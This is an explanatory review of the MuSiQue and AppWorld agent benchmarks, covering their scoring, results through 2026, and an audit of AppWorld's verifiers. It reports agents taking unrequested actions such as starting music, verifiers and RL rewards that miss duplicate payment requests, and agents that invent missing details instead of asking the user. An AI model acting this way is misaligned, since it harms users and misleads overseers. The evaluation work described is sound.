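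The method needs a separate call to the model for every sentence of reasoning, and the model must handle long inputs. The smallest model in the study, with 0.2 billion parameters, found more of the right paragraphs but did not answer better. Because the method uses the model's own sentence as a search query, a false sentence can also send the next search in the wrong direction. Even with IRCoT, GPT-3 reached only 36.5 F1 on MuSiQue.

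### From IRCoT to search agents

These scores are now out of date, but search agents still alternate between reasoning and searching, with more freedom over how they do it. IRCoT searches after every sentence and uses that sentence as the query. Its paper suggested, as future work, letting the model decide when to search. According to *s3* (2025), the later system Search-o1 does this through prompting alone, with the model issuing queries in the middle of its reasoning. *Search-R1* (2025) trains the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer matches the correct one. Both *s3* and *Search-R1* include IRCoT as a baseline that needs no training.

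MuSiQue is now used to train such agents. The model in *ReSearch* (2025) learned to search by training only on MuSiQue questions, and it also improved on other benchmarks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) repeated this with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters. Its average exact-match score on seven benchmarks, six of which it had not trained on, rose from 9.2% to 35.2%. Exact match gives credit only when the answer has the same wording as the reference. However, rewarding the final answer brings back the problem that DiRe exposed, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful reasoning. MuSiQue's filters should make such guesses rarer, which may help explain why it works well for training.

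MuSiQue is still hard for small agents when used as a test of open search. *PiCA* (2026) lists Search-R1 at 10.3% and 14.6% exact match for the two model sizes it compared. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), an agent with 7 billion parameters scored 30.4% overall, with 40% on two-hop questions and 10% on four-hop ones.

*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) again argues against relying on a single search, this time with newer systems. One search gave 7.8% or 11.0% exact match, depending on the search method, while repeated searching gave about 21%. An agent that explored the collection directly, without a search engine, got 26.9%. Both approaches needed many model calls per question, more than 70 for repeated searching and about 39 for direct exploration. IRCoT got 26.5% exact match in 2022, but it searched a small collection assembled from MuSiQue's own paragraphs, so the similar scores don't show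 a lack of progress.

It is less clear whether searching or reasoning is now the main obstacle. In a sample of 100 wrong answers from the agent in *Knowing When to Ask*, 48 occurred because a reasonable query returned an unhelpful passage. In another 19, the model had the right facts but combined them wrongly or settled on the wrong answer. *PRISM* (2025) found that about 53% of its system's wrong answers on MuSiQue came after it had retrieved all the necessary evidence. The two systems search differently, and better retrieval means that a larger share of the remaining errors come from reasoning. Exact match also counts some correct answers as wrong because of their wording.

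### What a high score on MuSiQue means now

MuSiQue is close to solved when models receive the paragraphs. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 of its questions, and the three averaged 87.4% correct. Some of the remaining errors are probably due to flaws in MuSiQue itself. The researchers checked 80 questions by hand and threw out seven because the question or the official answer was ambiguous, incomplete or wrong. On the other 73, the same models averaged 94.9%.

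The supporting paragraphs have problems too. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026), an AI judge rated 18.3% of 3,275 steps unanswerable even though a search had found the official paragraph for each. When the search had missed the official paragraph, the judge rated 15.0% of steps answerable because another passage contained the fact. These are rough estimates, since an AI judge makes mistakes too.

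Tao and colleagues then ran a test much like DiRe. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they removed one necessary paragraph at a time. On MuSiQue, this stopped the model from giving the right answer only 27.4% of the time on average, while removing irrelevant text of similar length made almost no difference. MuSiQue still did better on this test than HotpotQA (16.6%) and 2WikiMultihopQA (17.0%), but on all three datasets the model usually still answered correctly without a supposedly essential paragraph.

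That does not show that the models were taking shortcuts, because they may have remembered the missing fact and linked it correctly to the rest. DiRe could not handle this case either. Models certainly know some of the material. *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models, all now old, the questions without any paragraphs. Exact match on MuSiQue ranged from 7% to 27%, with GPT-4o the highest. GPT-4o scored 41% on HotpotQA, so MuSiQue was less answerable from memory.

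Fang and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models had memorised parts of the datasets. But the questions come from Wikipedia, and a model that has learned enough from it could answer some of them without having seen MuSiQue. Removing the paragraphs cannot show which explanation is correct. Either one is a problem for measuring whether a model reads and links the text it is given.

Tao and colleagues rebuilt the questions to try to stop models from relying on remembered facts or easy guesses. They replaced real names with invented ones and added a complete rival path for each step. In one example, Evan Hale's son wrote a manuscript displayed in one museum, while Hale's nephew wrote another in a different museum. A model that looks only for a manuscript in a museum cannot tell which one the question is about.

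On the rebuilt questions, removing a necessary paragraph stopped the model from answering correctly in 94.4% of cases. The researchers used the 73 sound questions to separate the effects of the changes. Invented names and rewritten evidence raised the figure from 23.3% to 57.9%, and adding the rival paths raised it to 91.3%. Remembered facts and a shortage of plausible wrong answers therefore both seem to have mattered, although rewriting the evidence may have had its own effect.

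Newer models do much better than GPT-4o on the rebuilt questions. GPT-4o scored 71.2% on the original versions of those 73 questions and 16.4% on the rebuilt ones, while the three 2026 models averaged 94.9% and 82.8%. The 2026 models' high scores on the original questions are poor evidence of multi-hop reasoning, but these models can usually link the facts when a question can't be answered any other way.

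## AppWorld: testing agents by what they change

A program can score a short answer to a multi-hop question by comparing it with the correct one, but many agent tasks don't produce such an answer. For example, an agent ordering groceries for a household might find the shopping list in a note or a text message, and it can search for the items in any order. Comparing its steps with a single reference solution would therefore reject many successful runs. Checking only its final message would miss some mistakes, because the agent could truthfully report that it placed the order without mentioning that it also cancelled last week's.

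AppWorld evaluates an agent's run with a program that compares the simulated apps' databases before and after the run. The agent must have made every change the task requires and caused no collateral damage, meaning changes the task did not call for. Collateral damage is a different fault from disconnected reasoning, which concerns how a model reaches a right answer.

A run should pass when R ⊆ D ⊆ A, where R is the set of changes the task requires, D the changes the agent made and A the changes the task permits. The set A is usually larger than R because apps add some records automatically, such as a notification when someone receives a payment request. If the task also asks for information, the tests compare the agent's answer with a reference answer, as *HyperAgent* (2026) explains.

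### The apps and the tasks

AppWorld imitates nine everyday services: Amazon, Spotify, Gmail, the payment app Venmo, the expense-sharing app Splitwise, the to-do list Todoist, the note-taking app SimpleNote, a phone and a file system. Agents operate them through 457 APIs. According to *ProST* (2025), a study from Stony Brook, AppWorld's databases hold about 370,000 rows in 101 tables and describe the digital lives of around 100 fictional people. A typical solution takes about 50 lines of code.

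The 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios, each with three variants. A scenario might be buying a shirt on Amazon, with a different colour and size each time. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of the program behind each scenario. The setup chooses a user and prepares a copy of the databases, the evaluation contains the tests, and a worked solution proves that the task is possible. Tasks use 9.5 APIs on average and 26 at most, according to *ToolSearcher* (2026), and include deliberate distractors.

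| Set | Scenarios | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 35 | 105 |
| Development | 20 | 60 |
| Normal test | 56 | 168 |
| Challenge test | 139 | 417 |

The challenge tasks are longer and use apps that the training tasks do not. The public release is slightly smaller than the original paper reported. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) found 90 training and 57 development tasks in it, though both test sets were complete.

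### From instruction to check

In one training task, the user wants the agent to send a Venmo payment request to each coworker who has not yet paid their share of a work dinner. The agent writes some Python code, sees what it returns and then writes more. It can print a list of the apps, then an app's APIs, then the instructions for using one of those APIs. It has to work out who still owes money and how much, then call Venmo's API once for each person. The benchmark's own solution sends three requests.

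Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, describes what the tests look for in this task, apart from the agent's answer:

- Only the expected database tables have changed.
- The agent has not edited or deleted any existing payment request.
- Each new request matches the share that its receiver owes.

An agent that sent all three requests but deleted an old one would therefore fail. So would one that missed a coworker or asked for the wrong amount. Abrich edited correct runs of 48 training and development tasks so that required changes were missing or wrong. In some edited runs, the agent did nothing and claimed success, while others left out the final change or altered one value. The tests rejected all 168 edited runs.

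The tests missed some duplicate actions. When Abrich repeated the last request in the dinner task, one coworker got the same request twice and the run still passed. The tests look up new requests by receiver, so two identical requests to one person count as one. The same thing happened in a task about adding songs to a queue. Repeating the last step changed the data in five of 16 scenarios, and the tests missed the duplicate in two of those. Adding a check on the number of new records caught both duplicates without rejecting any correct run. AppWorld's guide for task writers already recommends such a check.

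Abrich heads a company that develops tools for checking whether automated actions had their intended effect, but the evidence is public. The evidence does not show that published scores are too high, because none of the audited tasks belongs to a test set. Among the 2024 baseline runs on the test sets, 29 repeated an identical payment request, and all 29 failed, though often for other reasons. The gap may matter more in training, because Abrich identifies three reinforcement learning methods that compute rewards from AppWorld's tests and would give the duplicate request full marks. These methods would neither encourage nor discourage billing people twice.

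The audit tested only one kind of unrequested change, repeating the last step. By accident, it also found that an agent in an earlier run of the song-queue task had started playing music without being asked, which neither the original nor the repaired tests detected.

### Scoring and the 2024 results

Task goal completion is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every test. Scenario goal completion is stricter, because a scenario counts only if the agent completes all of its variants. An agent that completes one variant by luck will probably fail others, where the names and amounts are different.

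GPT-4o did best in 2024. It completed 48.8% of the normal tasks and 32.1% of the scenarios, according to Princeton's leaderboard *AppWorld Normal*. If it had succeeded on each task independently with the same probability, it would have completed all three tasks in only about 12% of scenarios (0.488³), so its successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. On the harder set, it completed 30.2% of tasks and 13.0% of scenarios, according to *AppWorld Challenge*.

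AppWorld won the Best Resource Paper award at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), according to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*.

### Scores in 2026

By April 2026, scores on the full normal set had reached about 89%. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) reported that figure for agents built on small models. An agent attempted training tasks while a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, analysed its failures and edited a playbook of written advice for it. After 30 rounds, the researchers tested the agent with the finished playbook on new tasks. The weights of the agent's model stayed the same throughout.

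The table separates this method from ordinary prompting and from training the weights. The scores are task goal completion, in per cent.

| Method | Model | Normal | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, 2024 | GPT-4o | 48.8 | 30.2 |
| Prompting, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 78.0 | 64.3 |
| Prompting, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Nano | 81.5 | 75.8 |
| Prompting, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 (24 tasks) | – |
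| Prompting, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 85.3 (102 tasks) |
| Learned playbook, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 89.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned playbook, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Nano | 89.1 | 83.7 |
| Trained weights, 2025 | Three copies of Phi-4 | 46.4 | 17.8 |

Chen and colleagues' GPT-5.5 result is probably the best guide to what a strong model can do without a playbook. It covers about a quarter of the challenge set, and GPT-5.5 also completed 70.6% of the scenarios there. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

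Learned advice does not always help. In the same study by Vassilyev and colleagues, another method of rewriting the agent's prompt lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's score on normal tasks from 81.5% to 76.2%. Scores for agents with a memory also depend on where the memory came from. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) tested its agent on the normal test set and on the training and development tasks that supplied its tips, so only the normal test measures how well the tips carry over to new tasks.

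The trained system in the table, from *ProST*, used one copy of Phi-4 to plan, one to write code and one to criticise the code. Training raised its normal score from 30.9% to 46.4%, but its challenge score only from 12.2% to 17.8%. Much of what it learned therefore did not carry over to longer tasks with unfamiliar apps. Small models can do better, since Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, which draws on the public leaderboard's files, lists 73.2% on 521 tasks for an entry using Qwen3-14B. The listing gives only the model's name, so it is unclear how much of that score came from extra training.

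An agent that scores 89% still fails about 18 of the 168 normal tasks. Failing a single test fails the whole task, whether the agent left a job unfinished or deleted something it should have kept, so the overall score does not measure how often an agent does damage. One agent could do damage far more often than another with the same score, and a careful user would prefer the one whose failures are mostly unfinished jobs.

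Comparing databases also wouldn't reveal that an agent had read private messages it had no need to see, because reading them leaves the data unchanged, and it can miss damage that the agent reversed before finishing.

### Public tasks and harder ones

AppWorld's apps are simulated, with documented APIs and a fresh copy of the data for every run, so an agent can fail safely. Real services are less orderly, and many offer no API for what a user wants done. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would handle them.

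The task instructions are also public. The Stanford AIMS Lab has released them with results for individual tasks, which it decrypted from the leaderboard's files. A developer could train on this material, deliberately or by accident. There is no direct evidence that such training explains the high scores, and knowing an instruction helps less here than in question answering, because the agent still has to make the right changes in the databases.

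New tasks can help show whether agents have merely adapted to the old ones. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated new tasks automatically. Most benchmark writers think of a situation and then work out which tools it requires. TASTE starts with a plausible sequence of tool calls, has a language model build a task around it, and then makes the task harder. In the customer-service tasks the researchers first designed the method for, this can mean adding misleading records, such as a flight on the right route with no seats left.

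For AppWorld, they made 50 basic tasks and 50 hardened tasks from the same groups of tool sequences, and ran four models once on each. The original tasks in the table are a separate sample of 24 from the normal test set. Scores are percentages of tasks completed.

| Model | Original | Basic | Hardened | Relative fall from basic to hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5 | 86 | 56 | 34.9 |
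| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0 | 84 | 50 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.2 | 84 | 60 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7 | 84 | 54 | 35.7 |

The falls of 28.6% to 40.5%, equal to 24 to 34 percentage points, are relative to the models' scores on the new basic tasks, not on AppWorld's own. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as targets when making the tasks harder, which could have exaggerated the falls for those two, but the other models also did much worse.

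These results show that agents that do well on simple tasks in AppWorld's apps can still fail at harder ones. The results are weaker evidence that AppWorld's own tasks are too easy. Compared with the original tasks, DeepSeek 3.1 scored higher on the hardened tasks and twice as high on the basic ones. The AppWorld results come from one run each on sets of 50 tasks, and Keren and colleagues call them preliminary.

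### When the agent should ask

The original tasks give the agent everything it needs, so they cannot test whether it stops to ask the user when it should. Trivedi co-led the work on AppWorld-UL, a set of 516 tasks adapted from the challenge set to test this. Some have instructions that are ambiguous or impossible to carry out, and others require the user's approval. In one task, the user's brother has asked for some shopping and sent money for it, and the user wants the agent to check with them before ordering if the amount does not match the price.

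The agent can send questions to a simulated user, a language model with a fixed list of facts it may reveal. To succeed, the agent must pass the usual tests and ask every necessary question. Chen and colleagues manually checked 312 of the simulated user's replies and found four mistakes.

The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks, and 35.7% of those that combined two or three kinds of problem. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% overall. When the researchers gave it the user's answers at the start, it completed 78.1%, close to its 85.3% on the original versions of the tasks. When the simulated user refused to answer, GPT-5.5 completed 12.8%. Most of the added difficulty therefore came from having to get information from the user, although part of the gap between 41.8% and 78.1% may reflect the extra requirement to ask every question.

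Some agents carried on as if the instruction made sense. Others noticed the problem but made up the missing detail, even though their prompt told them to ask for help instead of making assumptions.
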